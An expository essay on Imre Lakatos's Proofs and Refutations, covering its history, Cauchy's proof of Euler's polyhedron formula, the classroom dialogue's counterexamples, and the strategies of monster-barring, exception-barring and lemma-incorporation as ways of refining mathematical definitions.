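# Lakatos's Proofs and Refutations as a model of how scientists refine their definitions

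## Euler's formula and the classroom dialogue

*Proofs and Refutations* (1976), by Imre Lakatos, is about how mathematicians arrive at their theorems and definitions. Most of the book is a conversation in an imaginary classroom. A teacher and some pupils have noticed a relation between the numbers of corners, edges and faces of polyhedra, which are solids with flat polygonal faces, such as cubes and pyramids. They try to prove that the relation always holds, but the pupils immediately raise objections. They also disagree about what a polyhedron is, so they keep proposing new definitions of the word as they attack or defend the proof. Lakatos thought that mathematics generally grows in this way, with definitions coming late and out of the argument. If he was right, a further question is whether physicists, biologists and others refine their terms in the same way, since they too must often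 study things that they cannot yet define well.

### Lakatos and the history of the text

Lakatos (1922–1974) grew up in Debrecen, Hungary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives a grim outline of his life. His mother and grandmother died in Auschwitz. After the war he worked for the communist takeover, vetting university teachers for the Ministry of Education, and in 1950 the regime he had helped build arrested him and sent him to a prison camp. After his release in 1953, he worked at a mathematics institute in Budapest, where he translated *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya's book on problem-solving, and first read the philosopher of science Karl Popper. He left Hungary in November 1956, after the Soviet Union crushed the uprising, and within two months was working on a doctorate at Cambridge. From 1960 he taught in Popper's department at the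 London School of Economics, where he later became better known for a theory of scientific research programmes.

Lakatos says in his thesis that Pólya suggested Euler's theorem and its history as a subject. Rédei, in *George Polya's reaction to Imre Lakatos' 'Proofs and Refutations'*, finds evidence in Pólya's letters that the theorem was part of the thesis plan the two men discussed. Lakatos wrote a first version in 1958–59 and read it to Popper's seminar. He included a reworked version in the thesis, *Essays in the Logic of Mathematical Discovery* (1961), and published a further revision as four articles in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1963–64. Gilbert Ryle, the editor of *Mind*, rejected some of the thesis material, partly because it had 63 long footnotes. By 1966 Lakatos had about 400 pages of an expanded book nearly ready. He put them aside to write an essay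 on Popper, expecting to return in a couple of months, but never finished them.

Two of Lakatos's students, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, published the book after his death. They reprinted the articles almost unchanged and added three pieces from his thesis: a chapter on a later, algebraic proof of Euler's formula, a case study from the theory of continuous functions, and an essay on the implications for teaching. They explain in the preface that mathematicians had often suspected the method suited polyhedra, which are easy to picture, but would fail for "real" mathematics. Worrall and Zahar included the first two pieces to allay that doubt.

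### The formula

Write V for the number of vertices (corners) of a polyhedron, E for the number of edges and F for the number of faces. The class's conjecture, meaning a general claim put forward for proof or refutation, is that for all polyhedra

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid on a square base has 5, 8 and 5, which also gives 2.

Leonhard Euler announced the formula in a letter of November 1750. He had been looking for a way to classify solids. Polygons can be classified by their number of sides, which always equals their number of corners. The number of faces is not enough to classify solids, since a cube and a pyramid on a five-sided base both have six. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, stresses that Euler had to invent part of the vocabulary. Older geometers had a word for the side of a polygon, and Euler introduced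 a new one for the edge of a solid.

René Descartes had come very close more than a century earlier. He knew that the angles at the corners of all the faces number 2F + 2V − 4, and that there are twice as many of these angles as edges. Substituting 2E for the number of angles and halving both sides gives Euler's formula. Whether Descartes therefore had the formula is disputed. Lakatos thought not, because Descartes was still thinking about angles and faces and had no reason to take the last step. The judgement is typical of Lakatos, who counts the choice of concepts as part of the discovery, though it may seem harsh given that the missing step is one line of arithmetic.

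Euler's own proof, which cut off a solid's vertices one by one, was faulty because the cutting can leave a shape to which the argument no longer applies. According to The Geometry Junkyard's *Twenty-one Proofs of Euler's Formula*, Adrien-Marie Legendre gave a complete proof in 1794, using angles on a sphere. It covered convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. The classroom dialogue uses a later proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. He presented it in a lecture in Paris in February 1811 and published it in 1813, as Brasselet and Nguyễn recount in *An Elementary Proof of Euler's Formula Using Cauchy's Method* (2020).

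### Cauchy's proof

The Teacher gives the proof in three steps.

First, we imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and its surface is thin rubber. If we cut out one face, we can stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. Edges may bend and faces may change shape, but the flat network has the same number of vertices and edges as the polyhedron, and one fewer face. So V − E + F is 2 for the polyhedron exactly when it is 1 for the flat network.

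Second, we draw diagonals across every face that is not a triangle, until only triangles remain. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so E and F both rise by 1 and V − E + F stays the same.

The third step is to remove the triangles one at a time. Removing a triangle with one edge on the outside of the network takes away one edge and one face, and again the two changes cancel. Removing a triangle with two outside edges that meet at a corner belonging to no other triangle takes away one vertex, two edges and one face, so the total changes by −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The last remaining triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total was therefore 1 throughout, and restoring the missing face makes it 2.

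For the cube the count runs as follows.

| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face cut out, rest stretched flat | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Five diagonals drawn | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Nine triangles removed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The nine removals must eliminate five vertices, so five of them take away two edges each and the other four take away one each, which accounts for the fourteen lost edges.

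In Lakatos's retelling of Cauchy's proof, the polyhedron's surface is made of rubber, but Cauchy imagined a rigid surface and did not think of bending the faces. In Lakatos's view, Cauchy's new idea was to treat the polyhedron as a surface, whereas Euclid, Euler and Legendre had treated it as a solid.

The third step works only if the triangles are removed in a suitable order. Removing one from the middle of the network takes away a face but no edges or vertices, so the total falls by 1. Removing one from the outside can also change the total. In one order that a pupil tries on the cube, the eighth triangle takes two edges with it but no vertex, because the corner between those edges also belongs to another triangle. The total rises by 1, and two separate triangles remain. Cauchy assumed that a suitable triangle always exists. For a convex polyhedron it does, and Eppstein shows why in *Euler's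 Formula, Proof 13*. If any two points inside the network can be joined by a path that doesn't touch its outer boundary, then at least two boundary triangles can be removed while preserving that property. If removing a given boundary triangle would cut the network in two, each piece is either a single triangle, which can be removed, or a smaller network that contains a removable triangle of its own.

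Finding a simple rule for the order in which to remove the triangles is harder than it looks. One published rule is to prefer two-edge removals whenever there is a choice, but Brasselet and Nguyễn construct a network on which it fails. They then complete the proof by subdividing the triangles, using only tools that Cauchy had. Cauchy's proof was therefore incomplete but repairable, at least for the solids he had in mind.

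### What the Teacher means by "proof"

When the Teacher has finished, one pupil declares that the conjecture is now a theorem, but three others each doubt a step. Alpha asks how anyone knows that every polyhedron can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Beta asks whether each new diagonal always makes a new face, and Gamma asks whether a triangle can really come off in only two ways. The Teacher replies that of course he is not sure.

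Alpha reasonably complains that the class started with one conjecture and now has three. The Teacher agrees, but proposes to keep using the word "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks the original conjecture down into "subconjectures or lemmas", smaller claims on which the proof depends. Here the lemmas are the three claims that the pupils have just questioned. The conjecture about solids now rests on claims about rubber sheets, a connection that neither Descartes nor Euler had thought of.

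In this sense a proof does not guarantee its conclusion, and the Teacher says he would be willing to "prove" a false conjecture. If the conjecture is false, he expects at least one of the lemmas to be false too, and looking for that lemma may teach the class more than the conjecture would have. He compares himself to Columbus, who set out for India and found something else. A proof also gives critics more claims to test, since a counterexample can now refute a lemma, the conjecture, or both.

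The Teacher's use of "proof" is strange, and a mathematician who wants to know whether a result is true can reasonably keep to the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the conjecture may not follow from the lemmas, even if every stated lemma is true. Still, the Teacher's usage fits what happened to Cauchy's argument. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians wrongly thought it had settled the matter for every polyhedron, but the argument remained useful despite its failure to do so.

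### The case against formalism

Lakatos was arguing against a philosophical view he called formalism. The word usually refers to David Hilbert's programme of studying mathematical theories by first turning them into formal systems, in which exact rules determine what counts as a formula and as a step from one formula to the next. Lakatos applied it to anyone who identifies mathematics with such systems. He included logicism, the attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and even intuitionism, which accepts only what a mathematician can construct.

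Formalists treat a proof as a sequence of formulas and a definition as an abbreviation that one could always do without. This is Lakatos's main disagreement with them about definitions. If they are right, a better definition is at most a more convenient one, and the pupils' dispute over "polyhedron" is about notation.

Lakatos gives two main arguments against formalism. The first, a historical one, is that if mathematics is the study of formal systems, then most of what people have called mathematics was something else, and Newton's work became mathematics only once Peano, Russell and Quine had formalised it. This is more a taunt than a refutation, since a formalist can say that Newton's work counts because it could later be formalised, a reply Lakatos himself mentions. The second argument concerns discovery. Lakatos says that in a formal theory a machine could settle some questions by following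 a procedure, and for the rest we have only what Quine called "unregimented insight and good fortune". Working mathematicians instead make a guess, look for problems with it, and revise it in light of what they find. Lakatos thought this activity has a logic that philosophers could describe.

Lakatos held that how a theory has grown bears on how good it is. Most philosophers of science at the time, including Popper, thought that discovery was a matter for psychologists and that philosophers should ask only what justifies a finished result. Lakatos does little more than assert his view in the introduction, so the evidence for it has to come from the classroom dialogue.

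Lakatos accepted that formal methods are useful, because some questions about a theory can be asked only once someone has formalised it. His editors, Worrall and Zahar, went further and argued in a note added to the book that there is "no serious sense" in which modern rigorous proofs are fallible. They are right, but such a proof shows only that the theorem holds if the axioms do. It does not explain how anyone chose those axioms and definitions.

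### Pólya, Popper and Hegel

In the thesis Lakatos named three "apparently quite incompatible" sources: Pólya's heuristic, Popper's critical philosophy and Hegel's dialectic.

Heuristic is the study of how people find solutions, as distinct from how they write them up. Pólya had already used Euler's formula to show how a mathematician guesses a general rule from examples and then tests it on new ones. Lakatos starts where Pólya's treatment stops, with the attempt at a proof. Pólya admired Lakatos's work but had a serious criticism. In a letter of October 1960, quoted by Rédei, he wrote that sound heuristic would deal with convex polyhedra first and leave the awkward cases for later. The mathematician Bartel van der Waerden found it absurd to leave "polyhedron" undefined. Rédei answers that Lakatos could not have followed Pólya's advice, because the theorem is true for convex polyhedra and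 there would have been no story to tell. That explains Lakatos's choice, but a case that needs a vague term to get started cannot show by itself that a vague beginning is better than a careful one.

Lakatos took from Popper the view that knowledge grows through bold conjectures and attempts to refute them. Popper had applied it to natural science, and Lakatos extended it to mathematics, which he thought Popper had wrongly exempted. He also softened Popper's position that a refuted conjecture should be abandoned. In the classroom dialogue, a pupil named Gamma takes that position and calls for surrender at the first real counterexample, but the Teacher overrules him.

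Hegel's influence is harder to measure, and scholars disagree about how much of it survived in Lakatos's later work. There is a fairly good case that Lakatos's view of mathematics owes a real debt to Hegel. Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg, in *Kneebone and Lakatos*, locate this debt in his attention to concepts that change during an argument. Formal logic requires that a word keep its meaning from premise to conclusion. In the dialogue, the meaning of "polyhedron" shifts while the pupils are reasoning about it. A logician would suspect a fallacy, but Lakatos treats the shift as rational. The logician Geoffrey Kneebone had already proposed such a view of mathematics in articles of 1955 and 1957, which Lakatos read and annotated at some point but never cited. The first recorded contact between the two men dates from 1962, after Lakatos's thesis, so they may well have reached the idea separately.

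### The dialogue and its footnotes

The pupils are named after Greek letters, and many of them speak for real people. Sigma is quoting Euler when he admits that he has no strict proof but says that so many cases leave no room for doubt, and a footnote gives the reference. Some pupils borrow from other areas of mathematics. Delta's disgust at the strange solids his classmates introduce comes from an 1893 letter in which Charles Hermite recoiled from functions that have no derivatives.

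Lakatos described the conversation as "rationally reconstructed or 'distilled' history", and said that the real history would "chime in" in the footnotes. The dialogue and the footnotes do not always agree. In class the proof comes before the star-shaped solid that breaks the formula, but the footnote records that Louis Poinsot had pointed out this exception in 1809, two years before Cauchy's lecture. Later a pupil called Pi tells the class that the early investigators had only well-behaved solids in mind. A footnote calls this "historically false", since Kepler had already studied star-shaped solids, and adds that this should worry nobody because "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos elsewhere made up a quotation from Galileo and remarked in the note that he had been unable to trace it.

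## Ways of defending a claim against a counterexample

The Teacher distinguishes local counterexamples, which contradict a step of the proof, from global ones, which contradict the conjecture itself. The cube was a local counterexample when a pupil removed its triangles in an unsuitable order. Alpha soon finds a global counterexample, more follow, and the pupils disagree about what to do with them.

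### The counterexamples

Alpha's solid is a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it. Its surface consists of two separate cubes, so it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as a cube, and V − E + F (vertices minus edges plus faces) is 4 instead of 2. Lakatos traces it to Simon Lhuilier, who published it in 1812–13 after noticing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection. The mineralogist Johann Hessel rediscovered it twenty years later, also from crystals.

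Alpha next joins two tetrahedra, which are pyramids with four triangular faces. Each has 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 faces. If they share an edge, the combined count drops by two vertices and one edge. If they share only a vertex, it drops by one vertex. In both cases, vertices minus edges plus faces equals 3.

Gamma offers a star polyhedron that Kepler had named the "urchin". It has twelve faces, each a five-pointed star whose five long sides cross one another. Alpha then offers a square picture frame with mitred corners. The mitres divide the front and the back into four four-sided faces each, and the inner and outer sides add another eight.

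Two more solids appear later. One is a cylinder, and Gamma counts its curved side as a face and its two circular rims as edges. The other, the "crested cube", is a small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face, which leaves a ring-shaped face around the small cube's base.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
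| Two tetrahedra sharing a vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Star polyhedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Picture frame with four-sided faces | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Crested cube | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

### Surrender

Gamma responds to the hollow cube with surrender. He accepts the counterexample, declares the conjecture false, and abandons it along with its proof. He says that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as effectively as ten. He is right about the sentence "for all polyhedra, V − E + F = 2" if the hollow cube is a polyhedron.

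But someone who surrenders gives up on finding out why the formula still holds for cubes, pyramids, prisms and many other solids. When the picture frame appears, Beta says it is a pity to lose a conjecture that held in so many cases. The Teacher is willing to give up the conjecture as it stands, but not the proof.

### Monster-barring

Delta instead rejects the hollow cube, because he believes that the class has proved a theorem and that anything conflicting with it must be excluded. He calls the hollow cube "a monster, a pathological case, not a counterexample". Monster-barring is saving a conjecture by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts as an instance. Delta is free to do this because nobody has yet defined "polyhedron". The definitions come in this order.

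1. Gamma offers the first one, in defence of the hollow cube: a polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces.
2. To exclude the hollow cube, Delta replies that a polyhedron is a surface consisting of a system of polygons. The hollow cube is then two polyhedra, one inside the other. A pregnant woman, he adds, is no counterexample to the claim that human beings have one head.
3. The joined tetrahedra each form a single connected surface, so Delta adds two conditions. Exactly two polygons must meet at every edge, and it must be possible to travel from the inside of any polygon to the inside of any other without passing through a vertex. Four polygons meet at the edge that the first pair shares, and in the second pair the only route from one tetrahedron to the other is through the shared vertex.
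4. The star polyhedron meets both conditions. Delta therefore redefines "polygon": exactly two edges meet at every vertex, and edges have no other points in common. The sides of a five-pointed star cross between its tips, so it is not a polygon.
5. To exclude the picture frame, Delta requires that through any point in space there be at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Every plane through the centre of the frame's hole cuts the frame in at least two.
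6. To exclude the cylinder, he requires that an edge have two vertices.

After the third definition, Alpha impatiently asks why Delta does not simply define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The conjecture would then be permanently safe, and there would be nothing left to investigate. Alpha is joking, but Lakatos found mathematicians who came close to doing this. Ludwig Schläfli accepted star polyhedra in general but denied that one of them was genuine because its V − E + F is not 2.

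Delta's definitions also have historical sources. August Möbius used the third in 1865 to exclude joined tetrahedra, and Ernest de Jonquières used the second and fifth in 1890 against Lhuilier's examples. The fifth is the worst because, as Lakatos points out, it also excludes some ordinary dented solids, so de Jonquières was rejecting cases that satisfied the formula. Delta also overstates his argument for it. He says that any plane through any point in the hole cuts the frame in two polygons, but near one side of the hole a tilted plane can cut out a single U-shaped one. His argument works if the claim holds at the centre of the hole.

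Gamma has a good argument against the fourth definition. If the sides of the star were wooden rods, he says, lifting one slightly would separate it from the rods it seems to cross. The crossings come from drawing the star on a flat blackboard. Delta then asks what the area of such a figure could be, and Gamma reminds him of his own claim that polyhedra have nothing to do with solidity. Mathematicians had defined areas for star polygons by counting some parts more than once.

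The pattern is familiar outside mathematics. *Mathematical Monsters* (Aberdein 2019) compares it with the "no true Scotsman" move. A man who believes that no Scotsman takes sugar with his porridge meets a Scotsman who does, and concludes that this other man is no true Scotsman.

### Why mathematicians spoke of monsters

Delta uses "monster" partly as a term of abuse, but Aberdein shows that it was also a technical term from biology. From the late eighteenth century, anatomists collected abnormally developed human and animal foetuses, which they called monsters. Henri Poincaré had such collections in mind when he complained in 1908 that logicians were filling a "teratological museum" with bizarre functions. His father was a professor of medicine, and his wife's grandfather, the naturalist Isidore Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, had coined the word "teratology" for the study of these abnormalities.

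The functions that upset Poincaré were continuous (their graphs have no breaks) but had no slope at any point. Mathematicians had assumed that a continuous function could lack a slope only at isolated points, and in 1806 André-Marie Ampère published what he took to be a proof. In an 1872 lecture, Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function that has no slope anywhere. Its graph is a wave made of smaller waves, which are made of still smaller waves, and so on without end. Mathematicians now study many such curves as fractals, and nobody thinks of excluding them.

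Aberdein concludes that a mathematical monster is as good an object as any other, and is a monster only relative to a classification scheme and the intuitions of the people who use it. This seems right, and it explains why monster-barring comes so naturally. When a case fits none of our categories, we can easily assume that the case is defective. But calling a case a monster is no reason to exclude it, since the categories may equally be what needs work.

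### Exception-barring

Exception-barring means accepting a counterexample and restricting the conjecture to a domain thought safe, without consulting the proof. Beta does this when he accepts that the hollow cube and the picture frame are polyhedra and concludes that the conjecture is true only of some polyhedra.

Delta keeps the sentence "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" but changes the meaning of "polyhedron", while Beta keeps the meaning and changes the sentence. They may end up making the same claim about the same solids, but Beta thinks the difference is more than superficial. He says that calling a case a monster means deciding it does not deserve study, whereas an exception remains an interesting object. Beta also openly acknowledges that the original conjecture was false.

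Beta starts by excluding exceptions one at a time. He first limits the claim to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the Teacher asks about the joined tetrahedra, Beta adds "multiple structure" to the list of exclusions. Alpha then mentions the star polyhedron, and Gamma the cylinder. The crested cube, which comes up later, has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure, but its value of V − E + F is 3 instead of 2.

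The real history was similar. Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, were confident that Lhuilier's list of exceptions was complete, but it did not include the joined tetrahedra, which Hessel published in 1832. Such lists can also exclude solids that satisfy the formula. The picture frame has a tunnel, but if it has no mitre lines, its front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. It then has eight fewer edges and six fewer faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. (Lakatos's article gives the number of faces as 8, evidently a slip.)

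Beta's second attempt is more cautious. He notices that the solids that first suggested the conjecture were mostly convex, so he restricts it to convex polyhedra. Lakatos modelled this on Niels Henrik Abel, who in 1826 blamed the errors in the theory of functions on generalising from functions that can be written as power series, and restricted himself to those. The Teacher replies that Beta's restriction may exclude too much or too little. A cube with one corner pushed in is not convex but still satisfies the formula, and Beta has given no reason to think that every convex solid does. Poincaré had the same worry about such restrictions, and in a remark that Aberdein quotes, he compared them to a fence built to protect a herd from wolves when some of the wolves may already be inside.

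Sigma agrees with Beta for a reason that Beta rejects. He thinks some theorems are true in principle but have exceptions, and he would accept both the theorem and the exceptions. Downing, in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, treats this as a separate position, exception-acceptance. It is hard to tell what Sigma is asserting. If he means "all polyhedra", one exception makes him wrong, and if he means "most polyhedra", he should say so. Beta at least ends up with a definite, testable claim.

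### Monster-adjustment

Monster-adjustment is redescribing an apparent counterexample so that it fits the conjecture. Rho does this with the star polyhedron. He thinks that everyone has given in too soon. He argues that Gamma has miscounted, so the polyhedron is not a counterexample and there is no need to exclude it.

The star polyhedron can be built by putting a five-sided pyramid on each of the 12 pentagonal faces of a dodecahedron. Gamma sees its faces as 12 large flat stars, each partly hidden under the pyramids. Rho sees only the 60 triangles on the outside, five on each pyramid. Gamma counts 30 edges, each running from tip to tip and crossing others at two places on the way. Rho counts the 20 crossing points as vertices along with the 12 tips, so each long edge becomes three short ones, making 90 edges.

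| What counts as a face | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The star | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| The visible triangle | 32 | 90 | 60 | 2 |

Nothing about the solid has changed. It is a counterexample if its faces are stars and an example if they are triangles.

Delta and Rho both keep the conjecture's original wording, but they reject the star polyhedron as a counterexample for different reasons. Delta accepts Gamma's count but denies that the object is a polyhedron, while Rho thinks it is a polyhedron that Gamma has miscounted. Rho says that those who see stars have sick minds and need treatment, and Kappa asks in reply how one tells a healthy mind from a sick one. Sigma then defends the stars with Kepler's argument that they reveal a new regular solid, with identical faces and corners, which someone who sees only triangles will miss.

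Alpha gives the best answer. He is willing to accept both descriptions of the star polyhedron, but under one of them it is still a counterexample, and Rho needs a better reason to ignore that description than inconvenience. Louis Poinsot gave no such reason. In 1809 he pointed out that the star polyhedron breaks the formula, but in 1858 he declared that the formula held for every polyhedron, including star polyhedra. Lakatos finds the explanation in a casual remark at the start of the later paper, that the theory of polyhedra can be reduced to the theory of those with triangular faces. Poinsot had changed what he counted, and he didn't acknowledge that this reversed his earlier view.

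Rho treats the crested cube the same way. He says that it has hidden edges joining the four corners of the small cube's base to the four corners of the large cube's top. Drawing them adds four edges and divides the ring into four faces, so the count becomes 16 − 28 + 14 = 2. When Beta protests that these edges do not exist, Rho gets him to agree that a salt crystal is a cube, then tells him that the edges of that cube are not really there either.

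Rho has a point, since no physical crystal has perfect edges and geometers always decide what to count. Aberdein allows that adjustment may be the best remedy when someone really has misread a figure. But Rho decides solid by solid, knowing which answer he wants. He could instead adopt a general rule that faces may not cross themselves or have holes, and apply it to every solid before counting. That would be a respectable convention, but it would not show that people who count stars as faces are mistaken.

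### The neglected proof

Lakatos's main objection is that none of these responses involves looking at the proof. Beta chooses convex polyhedra as his safe domain by thinking about which examples had worked, without asking whether the proof proves the new claim. When the Teacher raises this, Beta replies that all the lemmas will be "manifestly true" for convex polyhedra. The Teacher points out that they had also looked manifestly true for all polyhedra until someone found an exception.

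The objection applies to Delta even though he constantly talks about the proof, because he treats it as a guarantee and never checks which solids it covers. If he had tried Cauchy's first step on the hollow cube, he would have found that the surface cannot be stretched flat after a face is removed. The picture frame fails at the same step. Knowing this is much more useful than calling both solids ugly, because it shows what they have in common and where the proof needs a condition. The Teacher's method, lemma-incorporation, starts from this failed step.

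Without such a check, nobody knows whether a repaired claim is true, and Delta's is false. The crested cube is a counterexample that satisfies all six of his definitions. Two faces meet at each of its edges, every edge has two vertices, and even the ring-shaped face technically fits his definition of a polygon. Delta had answered counterexamples one at a time, and he had no reason to expect his definitions to rule out the next one.

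The objection is weaker against Beta's retreat to convex solids. The formula does hold for them, as Legendre had proved in 1794, and restricting a theorem to a safe domain and then proving it there is legitimate. The Teacher eventually concedes this, and describes how the best exception-barrers then check whether the proof used convexity, find that it did not, and widen the theorem. Lakatos says in an opening note that critical remarks from Pólya and van der Waerden prompted him to improve his treatment of exception-barring. Part of the objection remains, because a restriction chosen without the proof does not explain why the formula holds, and so gives no idea how far beyond the convex solids the formula extends.

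### When barring a case is reasonable

It is sometimes right to bar a case. Lakatos gives monster-barring a better advocate in Eta, who read as a schoolboy that mathematicians had proved Euler's theorem in general but that it "suffers exceptions". He found this intolerable, examined the exceptions closely, and decided that they were not really polyhedra. Alpha says that the muddle explains Eta's choice but does not justify it. Still, a definition that makes clear what the theorem is about is better than a theorem that is supposed to be true despite having exceptions.

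Barring is also reasonable when a definition turns out to cover more than its author meant. Legendre defined a polyhedron as a solid bounded by flat faces, which includes the hollow cube, though he almost certainly did not have such solids in mind. The pupil Pi later defends Delta on these grounds. This leaves open whether Alpha has refuted Legendre's claim or changed its subject. Currie similarly argues in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* that when nobody has precisely characterised a class of objects in informal mathematics, one can sometimes reject an apparent counterexample as the wrong kind of object. Pólya set the cylinder as an exercise, and few people would call his answer an evasion, though it is the same as Delta's sixth definition, that an edge should end in corners.

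Some monster-barring is unavoidable. Near the end of the dialogue, Kappa, the class sceptic, argues that one can refute any statement by stretching its terms. He "refutes" 2 + 2 = 4 by ordering two two-pound articles, which arrive in a one-pound box and so weigh five pounds in total. Gamma, who began by demanding surrender at the first counterexample, now wants a limit on what may count as one, and Delta is pleased to note that even Gamma has become a monster-barrer. The pupil Theta agrees that they must stop stretching terms when it destroys rational discussion instead of helping knowledge to grow, but he does not say exactly when that happens.

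Ian Dove goes further and treats barring as a legitimate part of mathematical argument. According to *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein and Ashton, 2023), he was answering philosophers who hold that proofs are not arguments because nobody needs to defend them against objections. Dove replies that mathematicians do defend them, citing the restriction of Cauchy's result to convex, simply connected polyhedra, which rules out solids such as the picture frame. Lakatos would call that exception-barring, so the example supports Delta less than Dove's label suggests, but it does show that narrowing a claim in response to criticism can be honest.

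A fair test of an exclusion is whether there is a reason for it besides the fact that the case breaks the formula. Some of Delta's definitions pass this test better than others. The rule that two faces meet at every edge has survived in textbooks, and Lakatos notes that topologists, who study surfaces for their own sake, like the definition of a polyhedron as a surface. The rule about planes and single polygons has no evident use except to exclude the picture frame. Delta introduced all three in a hurry and under attack, so a definition's defensive origin does not show whether it is good.

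## Definitions produced by analysing a proof

The Teacher narrows the conjecture too, but he takes each new condition from the proof. When a solid violates the formula, he works through Cauchy's argument with that solid until a step fails, then makes the lemma behind that step a condition of the theorem. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, and it is the core of his method of proofs and refutations. Lemma-incorporation produces definitions that few people would have thought of without the proof.

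### Lemma-incorporation

The Teacher accepts the picture frame as a polyhedron and begins with why it fails the first step of Cauchy's proof, the stretching. Alpha explains that the solids that pass are those we could pump up into a ball, whereas the frame would pump up into a ring, like the inner tube of a tyre.

The frame cannot be stretched flat, because we can draw two loops on it that cross exactly once. One runs along the front of the frame, all the way round the hole. The other runs round one of the frame's four bars, passing through the hole and back over the outside. On a flat sheet, two loops that cross must do so an even number of times, because a loop that enters the other also has to leave it. Stretching does not change the number of crossings. Cutting out a face does not help either, since we can draw the loops so that they miss it.

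The Teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if we can stretch it flat after removing a face, and he now claims only that simple polyhedra satisfy the formula. The new condition excludes the frame, the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the star polyhedron, which Delta had needed four definitions to exclude. The Teacher restricts the conjecture to the solids for which the guilty lemma holds, whereas Beta had restricted it to convex solids.

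Alpha refutes the improved conjecture almost at once with the crested cube. This solid can be inflated into a ball, so it is simple, but its V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, not 2. The Teacher goes back to the proof, and Beta finds the problem in the second step, which draws diagonals. A line from the inner boundary of the ring-shaped face to the outer one does not divide the face, so it adds an edge but no face.

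The ring-shaped face is the only thing that makes the proof fail for the crested cube. With one of the other faces removed, V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but the proof requires 1. Drawing one line across the ring adds an edge without adding a face, which gives 16 − 25 + 10 = 1. Every diagonal after that adds one edge and one face, as the proof requires.

Beta expects the Teacher to restrict the theorem to polyhedra with triangular faces. That would exclude the ordinary cube, for which the proof works perfectly well. The lemma that failed was that a diagonal always divides a face into two, and the Teacher calls a face "simply connected" if every diagonal does divide it. (Topologists now use the term for a region in which any loop can shrink to a point, and a loop round the hole of a ring cannot.) The theorem becomes:

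For every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected, V − E + F = 2.

Delta, now persuaded of the method, asks why the class does not turn every lemma into a condition. Alpha replies that the proof also relies on triangles having three corners, which nobody wants to state as a condition in the theorem. The pupils agree to leave out lemmas that are trivially true and lemmas that follow from others already on the list. The claim that the triangles can be removed in some suitable order follows from the others, because it can be proved for any network that came from a simple polyhedron with simply connected faces.

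### Three kinds of counterexample

The theorem now has the form "if these lemmas hold for a solid, the formula holds for it". Lakatos calls the list of lemmas a proof-analysis, to distinguish it from the proof, which is the thought experiment. A solid can be a counterexample to the lemmas, the formula or both, and Lakatos gives a rule for each of these situations.

| Contradicts a lemma | Contradicts the formula | Example | Response |
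|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's network | Replace the lemma with one that the example does not refute |
| Yes | Yes | Picture frame | Make the lemma a condition of the theorem |
| No | Yes | Cylinder | Find an unstated lemma that the example violates, and make it a condition |

The cube is only a local counterexample, meaning that it refutes a lemma but not the theorem. Making the refuted lemma a condition of the theorem would be logically safe, but a pupil named Omega points out that the theorem would then apply only to the tetrahedron. The Teacher instead weakens the lemma from "any triangle" to "the triangles in a suitable order".

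The picture frame is a counterexample to both the original conjecture and a lemma. Adding that lemma as a condition restricts the theorem to simple solids, so the frame, which is not simple, is no longer a counterexample to it.

A case that satisfies every listed lemma and still violates the formula is much more serious, because it refutes the theorem itself. Alpha had thought this impossible. If it happens, the proof must have relied on an assumption that nobody wrote down.

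### The cylinder and hidden lemmas

Gamma finds such a case in the cylinder, which everyone had taken for a joke. Its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, and he argues that it meets both conditions. If we remove the bottom, the rest stretches flat. A diagonal joins two vertices, and the cylinder has no vertices, so it has no diagonal that fails to divide a face. Logicians call the statement that every diagonal of the cylinder divides a face vacuously true. Lakatos notes that counting such statements as true was a major innovation of the nineteenth century.

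Alpha protests that the lemma always meant that there should be at least one diagonal. His wording is too strong, because a triangle has no diagonals and his clause would therefore exclude the tetrahedron. Gamma states the assumption better when he says that diagonals must be able to divide every non-triangular face into triangles. The proof needs this, and its second step cannot begin on a cylinder. Gamma later adds the condition to the theorem that the edges of the faces end in vertices. We can check that the missing vertices cause the problem by marking one on each rim and joining them with a seam down the side. The cylinder then has 2 vertices, 3 edges and 3 faces, and 2 − 3 + 3 = 2.

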